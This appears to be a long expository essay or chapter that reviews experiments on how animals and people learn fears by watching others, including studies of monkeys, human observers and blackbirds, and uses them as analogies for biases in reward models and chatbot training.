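In *Anxious behaviour in a demonstrator affects observational learning*, Selbing and Olsson (2019) examined what happens when a demonstrator doesn't distinguish danger from safety. They filmed the same man in two versions of an experiment. In both, he wore headphones and watched two coloured squares. The danger colour appeared twelve times, and on nine of those he heard six seconds of someone wheezing as if choking and reacted with obvious dislike. The safe colour never came with the sound.

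The versions differed in his expression beforehand. In one, he frowned and squinted only at the danger colour, and in the other he did so at both colours, the way anxious people often respond to both safe and dangerous things. Each of 79 people saw one version and was then shown the squares directly. They believed they might now hear the sound themselves, though they never did.

Both groups told danger from safety equally well, in their stated expectations and in how strongly they startled, although Selbing and Olsson had expected the anxious demonstrator to blur the difference between the colours. The difference in expectations faded more slowly in the group that watched him, and on the last trial only that group still expected the sound more with the danger colour. The researchers suggest that the man's anxiety made the sound seem worse or harder to predict.

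These observers did not copy the anxious man's responses faithfully, because he treated the colours alike and they didn't. They did better at judging which colour signalled harm because the film gave them separate evidence of it. A loudspeaker symbol appeared whenever the sound played, and the man reacted again. Without the symbol and that second reaction, the observers would have seen the same frown with both colours and had no way to tell which one signalled harm. Selbing and Olsson accept that their result doesn't extend to such cases.

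The man also seemed only mildly anxious in the anxious version. Observers rated his anxiety at an average of 7.4 out of 12 in that version and 6.3 in the calmer one, a difference that could be due to chance. One result does fit the original prediction. People who had seen the calmer version said afterwards that they had worried less about the safe colour than about a new colour they had never seen him react to, while those who had seen the anxious version said they had worried about both equally. An anxious demonstrator may therefore teach people what is dangerous but teach them less effectively what is safe.

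### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Seeing the outcome also makes up for a demonstrator's lack of skill. In an experiment in *Learning From the Behaviors and Experiences of Others* (Selbing, 2017), 42 people repeatedly chose between two pictures, one with a 20% chance of a shock and the other with an 80% chance. Before choosing, they sometimes saw what a demonstrator had chosen. The demonstrator was an actor posing as another participant, and a computer controlled the choices. The demonstrator learned the task quickly for some observers and chose at random for others.

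The demonstrator's skill mattered only when observers saw the choices without the outcomes. In that case, they did better with the skilled demonstrator, whom they increasingly copied, and mostly did not copy the one who chose at random. When observers could also see whether the demonstrator got a shock, they learned equally well from either, because a bad choice followed by a shock is informative too.

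Even a perfect demonstrator's choices convey little about danger. Selbing illustrates this with someone choosing among five options worth between −50 and 50, using a standard formula for imperfect choice:

P(option) is proportional to e^(value/10)

If the values are evenly spaced, 1,000 choices will include the best option about 918 times, the second best 75 times, the middle one 6 times, and the two worst less than once in total. An observer can easily see which option to copy, but can't tell the disastrous option from the bad one. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning when the data come from careful people, who rarely go near the worst outcomes.

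A demonstrator's skill can matter even when the observer sees the outcomes. In Selbing's simulations, a knowledgeable demonstrator helped when there were more than two options and the observer began with low or average expectations of them. A demonstrator who chooses at random among ten options rarely picks the best one, so the observer gets less evidence about it.

### Reputation and status

Observers also respond to what they have heard about a demonstrator. Selbing and Olsson (2017), in *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation*, found that people learned less well from demonstrators described as poor at the task, whatever their actual ability. Observers' pupils widened less just before these demonstrators chose, and observers made more mistakes about how many shocks these demonstrators had received. Both results suggest that observers were less attentive to these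 demonstrators and so missed useful information, since the outcomes were visible to them.

This result may not be reliable. In *Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior*, Selbing, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar task with 45 people in a brain scanner. Participants performed equally well whether the researchers had described the demonstrators as the best or the worst. But they were more likely to repeat the choices of the "best" demonstrators, even though every demonstrator chose at random.

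A larger experiment in *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* also found an effect of reputation. Its 303 participants watched someone interact with members of different groups, and they picked up that person's preferences between the groups more strongly if they believed the person had done well on a reasoning test. The interactions came from the same set in both conditions, so the people thought to have done well hadn't given better evidence about the groups.

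A demonstrator's high social status could strengthen or weaken what observers learn. Observers may trust high-status people to know what they are doing, or they may empathise more with low-status people and so watch their suffering more closely. Pan, Vinding and colleagues (2023), in *A Brain‐To‐Brain Mechanism for Social Transmission of Threat Learning*, tested this with 60 observers. They filmed three demonstrators learning which image came with electric stimulation, and recorded the demonstrators' brain activity. They then used a maths competition to make half the observers feel superior to the demonstrator and half feel inferior, and recorded the observers' brain activity as they watched the film.

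Skin and pupil responses showed that both groups learned which cue signaled danger, and the demonstrator's status made no detectable difference. In a learning model fitted to the skin responses, however, observers of a low-status demonstrator began the test with a larger gap between their expectations for the danger cue and the safe cue. The direct measures deserve more weight because the fitted values depend on the model being right.

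Pan and colleagues also found that observers whose brain activity was more closely synchronized with the demonstrator's later showed more learning. In the low-status group, this synchrony was stronger for the danger cue than for the safe one, perhaps because these observers shared more of the demonstrator's attention and emotion. This is evidence of faithfulness to the demonstrator, but an observer's brain activity could presumably also synchronize with that of someone who was frightened of the wrong thing.

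### Learning whom to believe

A sensible observer would judge people by their record instead of their status. Philip Pärnamets and Andreas Olsson examined how people do this in *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning*. Their 81 participants chose between two options that carried different risks of a shock. Before each choice, a partner's face on the screen looked to one side. Two of the four partners tended to look towards the more dangerous option, while the other two looked either way at random. One partner of each kind had a frightened expression and the other a neutral one. Participants saw each partner in three separate blocks of 12 trials, with new options in each block.

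The model that best explained their choices learns two things separately: how safe each option is, and how reliable each partner is. Prediction errors update both. In simplified form, the model combines them like this:

value of an option = w × S + (1 − w) × A + b

S is the participant's own estimate that the option is safe. A is the support the option gets from the partner's advice, which depends on how reliable that partner has been. The weight w averaged 0.68, so most people trusted their own experience more than the partner's advice. The bonus b, about 0.07, applies to an option only when a frightened partner has recommended it by looking at the other option.

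For example, suppose that a partner with a learned reliability of 0.8 looks in fright at the left-hand option. Both options are new, so S is 0.5 for each:

Right: 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.07 ≈ 0.67

Left: 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.40

The participant will probably choose the right-hand option. If it then gives several shocks, S might fall to 0.3 on the right and rise to 0.7 on the left. The totals become 0.53 and 0.54, and the participant's own experience has just about cancelled out the advice. (The reliability and the values of S are invented.)

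Keeping the two estimates separate lets people apply what they know about a partner to unfamiliar options. On the first trial of the third block, when nobody had any experience of the new options, participants picked the safer one 84% of the time with the reliable frightened partner and 70% with the reliable neutral one. With either unreliable partner, they picked it 54% of the time, close to chance.

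The fear bonus is harder to justify, because it is the same whether or not the partner is reliable. Participants had learned that the random partners' gaze was uninformative, but they still tended to make slightly fewer safe choices when the face was frightened than when it was neutral.

The pairwise formula for reward models has no term for reliability, so it gives every rater the same credibility.

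### What agreement between raters measures

Developers often check ratings by asking several people to judge the same answers and counting how often they agree. The result depends heavily on what they count as agreement. When two of Cook and Mineka's investigators scored the same monkeys, they recorded 42 fear behaviours between them, and both noted 36 of these, an agreement of 86%. Including the occasions when neither recorded anything as agreement would have raised the figure above 99%.

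Rare reactions to chatbots cause the same problem. Hearts were so rare in Meta's data that a model that always predicted "no heart" would be 99.9% accurate but useless. Han and colleagues avoided this by checking whether the model scored answers with a heart higher than answers without one, a test on which guessing gets only 50%.

Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 80% of raters prefer one and 20% prefer the other. Two raters chosen at random will agree in this share of cases:

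0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A model that always identified the majority's favourite would match a new rater's choice 80% of the time. Without knowing who the rater was, no model could do better than this on judgements kept out of training. If the developers dropped every pair that divided the raters, measured accuracy would rise even though the model had not improved.

Accuracy on held-out judgements shows whether the model separates answers as the raters do, and the 0.95 correlation between predicted and actual heart rates is evidence of the same kind. Neither figure measures harm. Kongsilp's polite customers show how large the gap between reactions and harm can be, since the improved judge read their reactions correctly and still passed on mostly failures.

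Held-out judgements also usually concern the same sort of answers as the training data, so a reward model can predict them accurately and still be wrong about the unusual answers a policy produces when trained for a higher score.

### What averaging removes

Raters disagree for at least two reasons. Some are careless or mistaken, and averaging over many people helps cancel out their errors. Others have different needs or values, and averaging hides these differences from developers, who should know about them.

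Suppose that 100 people rate some advice about fasting from 1 to 5. Ninety give it a 5. The other ten have diabetes, so the fast could be dangerous for them, and they give it a 1. The average is 4.6. A more cautious answer that puts nobody at risk would score lower if everybody rated it 4.5.

Training on a majority vote loses even more information, because it treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Recording the share of raters who preferred each answer preserves the size of the split, but not who was on each side. To give the ten people with diabetes different advice, a system needs data showing that their objections have something in common. It could predict ratings separately for different groups, or use what a user has said about their health. Both the reward model and the policy need this information, or the policy will still write one answer for everyone.

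For careless raters, developers can extend the pairwise formula with a reliability k for each person:

P(rater prefers a to b) = sigmoid(k × (r(a) − r(b)))

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, a rater with k = 1 prefers it 73% of the time and one with k = 3 prefers it 95% of the time. A rater with k = 0 chooses at random, so their choices provide no information about the scores. A rater with a negative k tends to prefer the lower-scoring answer.

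Reversing the sign of every k and every score leaves all the formula's predictions unchanged, so the ratings fit equally well whether most raters prefer good answers or bad ones. This ambiguity resembles the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards. Developers have to assume that most raters choose the better answer more often than chance, which is a reasonable assumption when they judge spelling but less reasonable when an answer flatters them.

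An older method, published by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, estimates each rater's reliability and the right answers together. It can start from the majority verdict on each item and calculate how often each rater disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the verdicts, giving more reliable raters more influence, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

This can overturn a majority. Suppose that one rater is right 90% of the time and calls an answer harmful, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time call it harmless. If harmful and harmless were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the answer is harmful are:

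(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%, although the vote was two to one the other way.

The calculation assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. If most of them are swayed by confident, flattering answers, the method will treat their view as the truth and mark down the one rater who resists it. Participants in the gaze experiment could avoid this error because the shocks showed them which partners had been right. Developers can run a similar check by including questions with known answers, but a rater who is reliable on those may not be reliable on questions about a divorce.

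### What happens over several steps

So far, each aversion has passed only once, from a demonstrator to an observer. Training on reactions can involve a longer chain: a user reacts, a reward model learns from the reaction, a policy learns from the reward model, and the policy's answers may then influence other users or train a later model.

Suppose that each learner keeps 80% of the difference between dangerous and safe cues. If the first demonstrator's fear differs by 10 points, the next learner's differs by 8, and the one after that by 6.4. After five steps, this share is left:

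0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

About a third of the difference remains, even though each step seemed to pass it on fairly faithfully. That loss would be serious if the cue were a venomous snake such as an adder, but welcome if it were a harmless one such as a grass snake.

Real chains don't have to fade like this. If each learner exaggerated the difference by 20%, it would be about two and a half times as large after five steps. Learners might exaggerate because they were already inclined to fear the cue, or because they saw several frightened people and didn't realise these had copied each other. Demonstrators can exaggerate too, like the museum visitors who made stronger facial expressions once they knew their expressions would count.

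A fear can also stay strong as it spreads if the strongest reactions are the ones passed on. One of the two monkeys in Cook and Mineka's films had grown up in the laboratory and learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey in an earlier experiment, yet her fear was still vivid enough to film. The researchers presumably wouldn't have used her if her fear had faded, and people are probably also more likely to notice and retell a dramatic reaction than a mild one.

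In machine training, the policy can restore a difference that has almost disappeared. When training rewards only the highest-scoring of several otherwise equal answers, even a small gap in scores decides which answer is rewarded, so the result is the same whether the reward model kept all of the original difference or only a third of it.

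## Why some aversions are learned more easily than others

How strong an aversion an observer learns depends on the cue as well as the demonstrator. Monkeys, for example, learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. Psychologists call this *prepared learning*, in which a pre-existing bias makes some associations easier to learn than others.

Reward models also start with biases, because developers build them from language models that have already learned from an enormous amount of text.

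### The same panic at a different object

In the first of their 1989 experiments, Cook and Mineka showed 22 laboratory-reared monkeys edited films in which the same recorded panic seemed to be a reaction to either a toy snake or a pair of silk flowers.

Monkeys that had watched the snake films hesitated to reach over toy snakes for food, but those that had seen panic at flowers reached over flowers as quickly as over wooden blocks. The flowers were more brightly coloured than the snakes, at least to human eyes, and neither object moved.

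But flowers differ from snakes in many ways, including not being animals, so Cook and Mineka used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit in the second experiment, with 20 new observers. This time every film included both toys. In one version the demonstrator panicked at the crocodile and stayed calm with the rabbit, and in the other the reactions were reversed.

| What the film showed | Feared the crocodile afterwards? | Feared the rabbit afterwards? |
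|---|---|---|
| Panic at the crocodile, calm with the rabbit | Yes | No |
| Panic at the rabbit, calm with the crocodile | No | No |

The monkeys that had watched panic at the rabbit even became slightly calmer around it.

The reversed films rule out an explanation based on general arousal. Both groups saw the same panic and both toys. If the panic had simply put the monkeys on edge, so that they shied away from anything resembling a reptile, those in the second row should have feared the crocodile too. They didn't, so the observers had to see the panic and the crocodile together to learn to fear it.

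Another possibility is that monkeys find it hard to learn anything at all about flowers. Cook and Mineka tested this in a separate experiment, in which toy snakes and flowers signalled that food was available. The monkeys learned about as quickly with flowers as with snakes. Their difficulty was therefore specific to linking flowers with fear. (This control used only the snakes and flowers, so it doesn't show the same for the rabbit.)

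To show what Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, call a selective association, an experiment must find that snakes work better than flowers as signals of danger. It also needs two controls: flowers must work as signals of something else, and snakes must have no advantage over flowers as signals of that other thing.

The same bias can help an observer work out what someone else is reacting to. In a 1987 experiment, Cook and Mineka showed monkeys a demonstrator reacting fearfully to a snake and flowers presented together, with no obvious way to tell which had caused the fear. The observers came to fear the snake but not the flowers. They faced the same problem as someone watching Ana wince at the mushroom, and their bias let them resolve it without a second observation.

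These results come from a few dozen monkeys in one laboratory. With about ten monkeys in each group, the experiments could have missed a weak fear of flowers. In the crocodile experiment and the simpler snake experiment, the last test came only two to five days after the final film, so neither shows how long the difference lasts.

### Where the bias might come from

Many people have phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but few have phobias of hammers, guns or electrical outlets, which can also hurt them. In 1971, Martin Seligman proposed that ancestors who quickly learned to fear recurring threats were more likely to survive and pass on the tendency. He expected such fears to form after very little experience, to be hard to extinguish and to respond poorly to reasoning.

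Ohman and Mineka developed this into a theory of a "fear module", a partly independent system centred on the amygdala. They think it responds most readily to dangers that threatened early mammals and primates, although a bad enough experience can create a fear of almost anything.

On this account, people inherit a readiness to learn the fear but still have to learn it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren’t Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* summarises research on infants that also suggests people aren't born with these fears but can acquire them very quickly. The laboratory-reared monkeys fit this description, since they were calm with toy snakes until they saw the films.

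Those monkeys are also the best evidence that the bias is inherited, because they had never met a snake, crocodile, rabbit or flower and couldn't have learned beforehand which ones to fear. The evolutionary history is less certain. Cook and Mineka acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of snakes preying on monkeys, and even less for crocodiles. The monkeys may have learned to fear the crocodile because it looks somewhat like a snake. Cook and Mineka suggested testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, and checking whether monkeys learn to fear harmless reptiles such as turtles.

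The psychologist Graham Davey raised a different objection in 1995. The demonstrators in the films were really looking at snakes. If monkeys react to snakes in a distinctive way, the observers may have recognized the reaction as alarm at a snake and sensibly ignored it when they saw it next to a flower.

Ohman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such a system of alarms in rhesus monkeys, and that an inborn one would itself support the evolutionary account. In the crocodile films, the demonstrators had also been reacting to snakes, yet the observers learned to fear the crocodile. An alarm that meant only "snake" can't explain that result, though one that meant "reptile" could.

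### Do people have the same bias?

The evidence from people is much weaker. In 1975 Arne Öhman and colleagues gave volunteers mild shocks together with pictures. When the picture showed something people can develop a phobia of, such as a snake, one shock was enough to produce a skin response that persisted without further shocks, while even five shocks weren't enough with neutral pictures. But the volunteers, unlike the monkeys, had heard about snakes all their lives, and may have kept responding because they had learned to expect harm from them.

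One way to test this is to compare snakes and spiders with modern objects that people also know to be dangerous. Ohman and Mineka describe an experiment in which skin responses to snakes and spiders outlasted those to electrical outlets. In another, responses to snakes outlasted responses to guns.

A third experiment, by Kenneth Hugdahl and Bjørn Helge Johnsen, seems to support the critics. Pictures of guns pointing at the viewer, followed by a loud noise, produced conditioning about as strong as pictures of snakes followed by a shock. Ohman and Mineka answer that the guns pointing at the viewer provoked larger responses even before the noises began. Participants also responded more to the gun pointing at them when it was a gun pointing sideways that signalled the noise. Ohman and Mineka therefore think the noise mostly amplified an existing reaction instead of creating a new one.

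They also cite experiments in which participants saw a series of pictures, each followed at random by a shock, a harmless signal or nothing. At the start, participants expected shocks after pictures of both ancient and modern dangers. By the end, they overestimated how often shocks had followed the ancient dangers, but not the modern ones. If learned expectations explained the whole effect, they should still have overestimated the shocks for both.

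However, the error for snakes and spiders occurred mainly in people who already feared them, and recent events, as well as evolution, can produce a similar bias about a modern danger. Participants didn't normally overestimate how often shocks followed pictures of a man holding a knife. They did when a rapist who threatened his victims with a knife was at large near their campus, and again after a fellow student was fatally stabbed.

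People's choices differ even less between ancient and modern dangers. *Socially Dependent Avoidance Learning* (Lindström, 2014) describes experiments in which people had to avoid shocks by choosing between pictures. Snakes, guns, threatening faces and faces from another racial group all had a similar effect. Compared with neutral pictures, they led people to choose better when they predicted shocks well and worse when they predicted shocks poorly. People with a stronger racial bias also made more biased choices when the pictures showed faces from another group.

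Ohman and Mineka had already accepted that a cultural association can become strong enough to work like an inherited one. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test in adults, because the theory can accommodate guns whether or not people learn to fear them the way they learn to fear snakes. Lindström's results suggest that once a bias exists, it affects choices in much the same way whatever its origin.

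Researchers have also disagreed about whether the original skin-response effect is real. In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice reanalysed Åhs and colleagues' review of 23 studies of skin responses to snakes and spiders. Only 10 of the 27 tests listed there found that these responses resisted extinction significantly more than responses to neutral pictures. Åhs and colleagues concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suspected that journals had mostly published the early successes.

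Del Giudice objects that counting successes ignores how small the studies were. He estimated that, when studies from Öhman's laboratory were left out, the type of picture accounted for only about 1% of the relevant variation in responses. A study of typical size, with 54 participants, would detect an effect that small only 27% to 54% of the time, depending on how closely a person's responses to the danger picture and the safe picture are related.

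After corrections, Del Giudice counted 11 significant results in 26 tests. If every study had been of typical size, an effect as small as his estimate would have produced about 7 to 14 significant results, and no effect would have produced about one. This comparison is partly circular because his estimate comes from the same studies. Unpublished failures would also make the record look better than it is. It seems fair to conclude, as he does, that the effect is probably real but much smaller than the first experiments suggested, and perhaps too small to explain phobias. He recommends large studies with methods and predictions registered in advance.

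Seligman's idea that these fears resist reasoning has less support. In *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning?*, Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020) used shocks to condition people to fear pictures of guns, snakes and spiders, then told them there would be no more shocks. The instruction reduced all these fears, with no detectable difference between the guns and the animals.

Another proposal is that the bias is in attention. Sotala (2020), in *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes*, quotes a paper arguing that people learn to fear snakes through the same mechanism as anything else, but that snakes attract attention without any learning. If snakes always attracted more attention than flowers, the monkeys should also have learned faster when snakes signalled food, and they did not. The proposal could still be right if snakes attract extra attention mainly when something frightening is happening.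 Ohman and Mineka accept that evolution may have worked this way, so their view is closer to this proposal than it first appears.

### Why evolution might keep a bias in a species that can learn

Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, used a computer simulation of 100 agents to examine whether animals still need an inherited bias if they can learn about danger by watching each other.

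Each agent repeatedly chose among ten options. Every option had a reward between 0 and 20, and in some simulations the rewards changed over time. Up to seven were also dangerous, and choosing one killed the agent half the time. When agents died, the survivors reproduced to replace them, and those that had collected more reward were more likely to reproduce.

All agents learned from their own rewards by the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Mutations could let an agent learn from what happened to another agent, or start life with the values its parent had learned. Mutations could also give an agent an inborn bias for or against any option, which it passed on to its offspring.

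The learned value and the bias together determined how likely an agent was to choose option i:

P(i) = e^(Q_i + B_i) / sum of e^(Q_j + B_j) over all options j

Q is the learned value and B is the inherited bias. Suppose there are only two options, both with a learned value of 10. Without a bias, the agent chooses each of them 50% of the time. If it has a bias of −2 against the first option, the probability of choosing that option is:

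e^(10 − 2) / (e^(10 − 2) + e^10) = 1 / (1 + e^2) ≈ 12%

Experience can override the bias. If the agent learns that the first option is worth 12, the probability of choosing it returns to 50%, and at 14 it reaches 88%. But an agent that tries an option only 12% of the time will be slow to discover that the option is better than expected, much like the people who never tried the danger door.

Inherited biases evolved reliably, even in populations where most agents also learned from others. Populations with these biases collected less reward from foraging than those without, because their agents kept to a few options and missed better ones. But their agents died from dangerous choices much less often.

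A bias is useful because an agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it. Inheriting a parent's learned values only partly solves this problem. Parents that learned only from their own experience could pass on which options had been rewarding but not which were fatal, because a fatal choice would have killed them. Agents learned which options were fatal only by watching others die, and they could then pass that knowledge on to their offspring.

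As more options became dangerous, agents evolved stronger biases towards the few safe ones, but their biases against options were about equally strong at every level of danger, including none. Lindström and colleagues attribute the aversions in safe environments to something like random drift, since these did little harm. An inherited aversion therefore doesn't prove that its object was ever dangerous.

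When the dangers themselves could change, agents that learned both from others and from their parents clearly dominated, and inherited biases contributed little. This may help explain why people rely on instruction and example to learn about traffic. But the simulation favored social learning, because agents could observe outcomes without error or penalty.

The simulation's formula also leaves out an important feature of the monkey experiments, where the bias seems to affect what a monkey learns rather than what it chooses. A bias of −2 against snakes would have made the monkeys hesitate before they saw any film, and they didn't. Their behaviour looks more like a difference in learning rate. Suppose a monkey starts with no expectation of danger, which we score as 0, and sees five panics. With a learning rate of 0.5 for snakes, its expectation rises to 0.97. With a rate of 0.05 for flowers,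 it rises to only 0.23. These rates are invented, and the low one would have to apply to fear but not to food.

### The same sum in a language model

The simulation's choice rule has a close counterpart in the training of chatbots. Before a policy trains on rewards, it is already a working language model, which developers call the base model. Developers often penalise the policy for moving too far from that model, as Meta did when it trained its chatbot to earn hearts. In the standard version, training aims for the highest value of:

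average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. The number β sets how much the reward counts, so a large β means a weak penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

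π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(β × r(x,y)) / Z

Here x is the user's request and y is a possible answer. The base model gives that answer with probability π_base, the reward model scores it r, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π_base(y|x) + β × r(x,y) − log Z

The base model's log probability corresponds to the simulated agent's inherited bias, and the reward corresponds to the agent's learned value. Statisticians would call the base model a *prior*, a starting belief that new evidence adjusts.

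For example, suppose that a base model gives answer A 88% of the time and answer B 12% of the time. That is the same split as in the agent with a bias of −2. If both answers earn the same reward, training leaves the split unchanged. If B earns 1 point more than A, the result depends on β:

| β | Probability of B after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (reward ignored) | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 88% |

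The prior matters most for answers that the base model almost never gives. Suppose B starts with a probability of one in a million and A has nearly all the rest. With β at 2, B needs a reward about 7 points higher than A's to become as likely as A. Under the pairwise formula for reward models, a 7-point gap means that raters would prefer B about 99.9% of the time. In practice, the policy might never reach that point, because training can only reward answers that the policy produces.

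Developers accept this drawback for a reason similar to the one in the simulation. A reward model can be badly wrong about unusual answers, so a policy that stays near its base model earns somewhat less reward but has fewer chances to exploit those errors. However, the penalty preserves the base model's bad tendencies as well as its good ones.

### Reward models with different starting points

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, so it can have its own prior. The formula leaves this out, treating the reward as if it came only from human judgements.

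Christian and colleagues looked for such priors in ten leading reward models that anyone can download. Each was built on a language model from one of two families, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Half of the 54 versions of the question asked about the worst thing instead.

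They then compared the scores for two groups of words compiled by psychologists. *Agency* words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect something like values and not just a bias toward certain words.

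The group averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlapped a great deal. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten favourites, on average 3.7 against 2.3. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were 5 and 0.

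These ten models came from different developers and had different training data, which might have caused the gap. So the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap appeared again. It was widest at the start and narrowed as training continued, but in a run with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking roughly a third of the way through.

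In a series of runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. The source of the comparisons mattered little.

In two cases the gap persisted despite plenty of data. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 comparisons they still differed from both of the others. A different team's pair of reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the bias too, but nobody has tested this separately.

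Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, two learners with different starting expectations will converge if they see the same outcomes often enough, because correcting each error removes part of the difference. But they converge only on cues they meet. Preference data mostly consist of ordinary requests and answers, which seldom reveal whether people value freedom above love. That could explain why the gap stopped shrinking, although Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

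The researchers traced the difference to the language models themselves. The original Llama and Gemma models, before any training on preferences or instructions, already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they assigned to the words. The researchers also compared 21 pairs of instruction-trained models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than the Gemma model did, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the differences are unlikely to be limited to small models.

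A bias from the base model can therefore enter training twice, once through the policy and once through the reward model. If the reward model has inherited a bias that adds half a point to one answer's score, then with β at 2 this multiplies that answer's odds by about 2.7, on top of any advantage it already had in the policy. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect of the reward model's bias but preserve more of the policy's original bias.

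Users of the finished chatbot may never notice where such a preference came from. A developer who chose a base model by its score on a standard benchmark would not notice either, since models with similar scores can differ in their values.

### What made the bias

The formulas for the agent and the policy have the same form, but the biases in them arose differently. If the preparedness account is right, monkeys easily learn to fear snakes because slower learners were more likely to die, so their bias has been crudely tested against actual harm. It can still be wrong because of drift or changed surroundings, as with the rubber snakes, but it carries some information about what used to kill monkeys.

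A base model gets its bias from learning to predict text. Training corrects it when it predicts the wrong next word, regardless of whether the text is true or would hurt someone who followed it. Llama's relative preference for "freedom" presumably reflects differences in the two companies' training text or methods, though Christian and colleagues didn't establish which. It doesn't show that a preference for "love" ever harmed anyone.

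Text contains a lot of information about harm because people write down warnings. This gives a language model a better prior than a monkey's in one respect, since safety manuals thoroughly cover dangers like electrical outlets, which evolution has had little time to prepare anyone for. But a model also learns from what people repeat without good reason, so it can acquire aversions to harmless dialects or words.

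Developers do select among models, and they withdraw some that behave badly, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. But this selection depends on which problems somebody measures or notices. Natural selection doesn't, because a monkey's bias can get it killed by a predator that never notices the bias.

The experiments also measured different things. Cook and Mineka showed monkeys the same fearful reaction to two objects, and the monkeys learned to fear only one. Christian and colleagues mainly measured which answers reward models preferred, so their results show more clearly that some answers start with higher scores than that models learn about some answers faster. A test closer to the films would take two kinds of answer that a reward model initially scored the same, give both the same number of bad ratings, and compare how quickly their scores fell. Repeating the test with good ratings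 would match the food control. If the score for one kind of answer fell faster after bad ratings but rose no faster after good ones, the model would have something like a monkey's readiness to fear snakes.

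## How mistaken aversions spread and persist

An animal predisposed to fear real dangers can still learn to fear harmless things. In 1978 Eberhard Curio, Ulrich Ernst and Willy Vieth, biologists at Ruhr University Bochum, tricked captive blackbirds into attacking a harmless bird. The tricked blackbirds then taught others to attack it.

### Six blackbirds and a honeyeater

European blackbirds mob predators. A blackbird that spots an owl makes a special call, and its neighbours come to help attack the owl.

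*Avian Social Learning* (Lefebvre and Boogert, 2010) describes how the experiment used this habit. Two blackbirds sat on opposite sides of a hallway, with a box between them that showed each bird a different object. The demonstrator saw a little owl, a predator it knew, and mobbed it. The observer saw a dummy of an Australian honeyeater, which wild blackbirds never meet. From the observer's side, the demonstrator seemed to be mobbing the honeyeater. Other observers instead saw a multicoloured plastic bottle about the size of the owl.

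The observers joined in the mobbing, and they mobbed the object again two hours later, when the demonstrator was gone. *The Adaptive Significance of Avian Mobbing* (Curio, Ernst and Vieth, 1978) found that they mobbed the honeyeater about as strongly as a real predator. They also learned to mob the bottle, but less strongly, so blackbirds seem to accept some objects as enemies more readily than others.

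The first observer then served as the demonstrator for a new bird, which learned to mob the honeyeater and became the next demonstrator. According to *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978), the habit can pass along a chain of at least six birds. Lefebvre and Boogert add that it didn't noticeably weaken as it passed from bird to bird.

Only the first observer misread what it saw. Its demonstrator was mobbing a predator, but the observer linked the reaction to a honeyeater. Every later bird saw a neighbour mob a honeyeater and learned to do the same. The reaction stayed strong as it spread, even though the honeyeater was harmless. The sixth bird's alarm added no evidence of danger, because it was copied.

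*Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) presents a model that could explain why the response didn't fade. In the model, animals find a warning call unpleasant from birth, and whatever comes just before the call takes on some of this unpleasantness. In simplified form, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the call in place of the shock.

Suppose the call is worth −10 (an invented figure), the honeyeater's value starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, as in their simulations. One call lowers the value to −1, ten calls to about −6.5, and further calls bring it close to −10.

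The next bird also learns from a warning call, and in this model the call has a value of −10 whichever bird makes it, so each bird's aversion moves towards −10 instead of towards a fraction of the previous bird's aversion. Real birds presumably call less vigorously when they are less alarmed, so the aversion might still fade over a longer chain.

The blackbirds had some chance to notice their mistake, since the honeyeater never hurt them. But a mobbed owl often does no harm either, so an uneventful encounter could equally mean that mobbing works.

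A habit can also spread widely with little copying. In 1921 people in the English town of Swaythling saw tits opening milk bottles, and by 1947 observers had reported it from nearly 400 places. Lefebvre and Boogert note no clear relationship between a town's distance from Swaythling and the date of its report, as we would expect if the habit had spread outwards from there. Captive tits and chickadees sometimes worked out how to open bottles alone, so many wild birds probably did too. The blackbird experiment is better evidence of copying because the researchers controlled what each bird saw.

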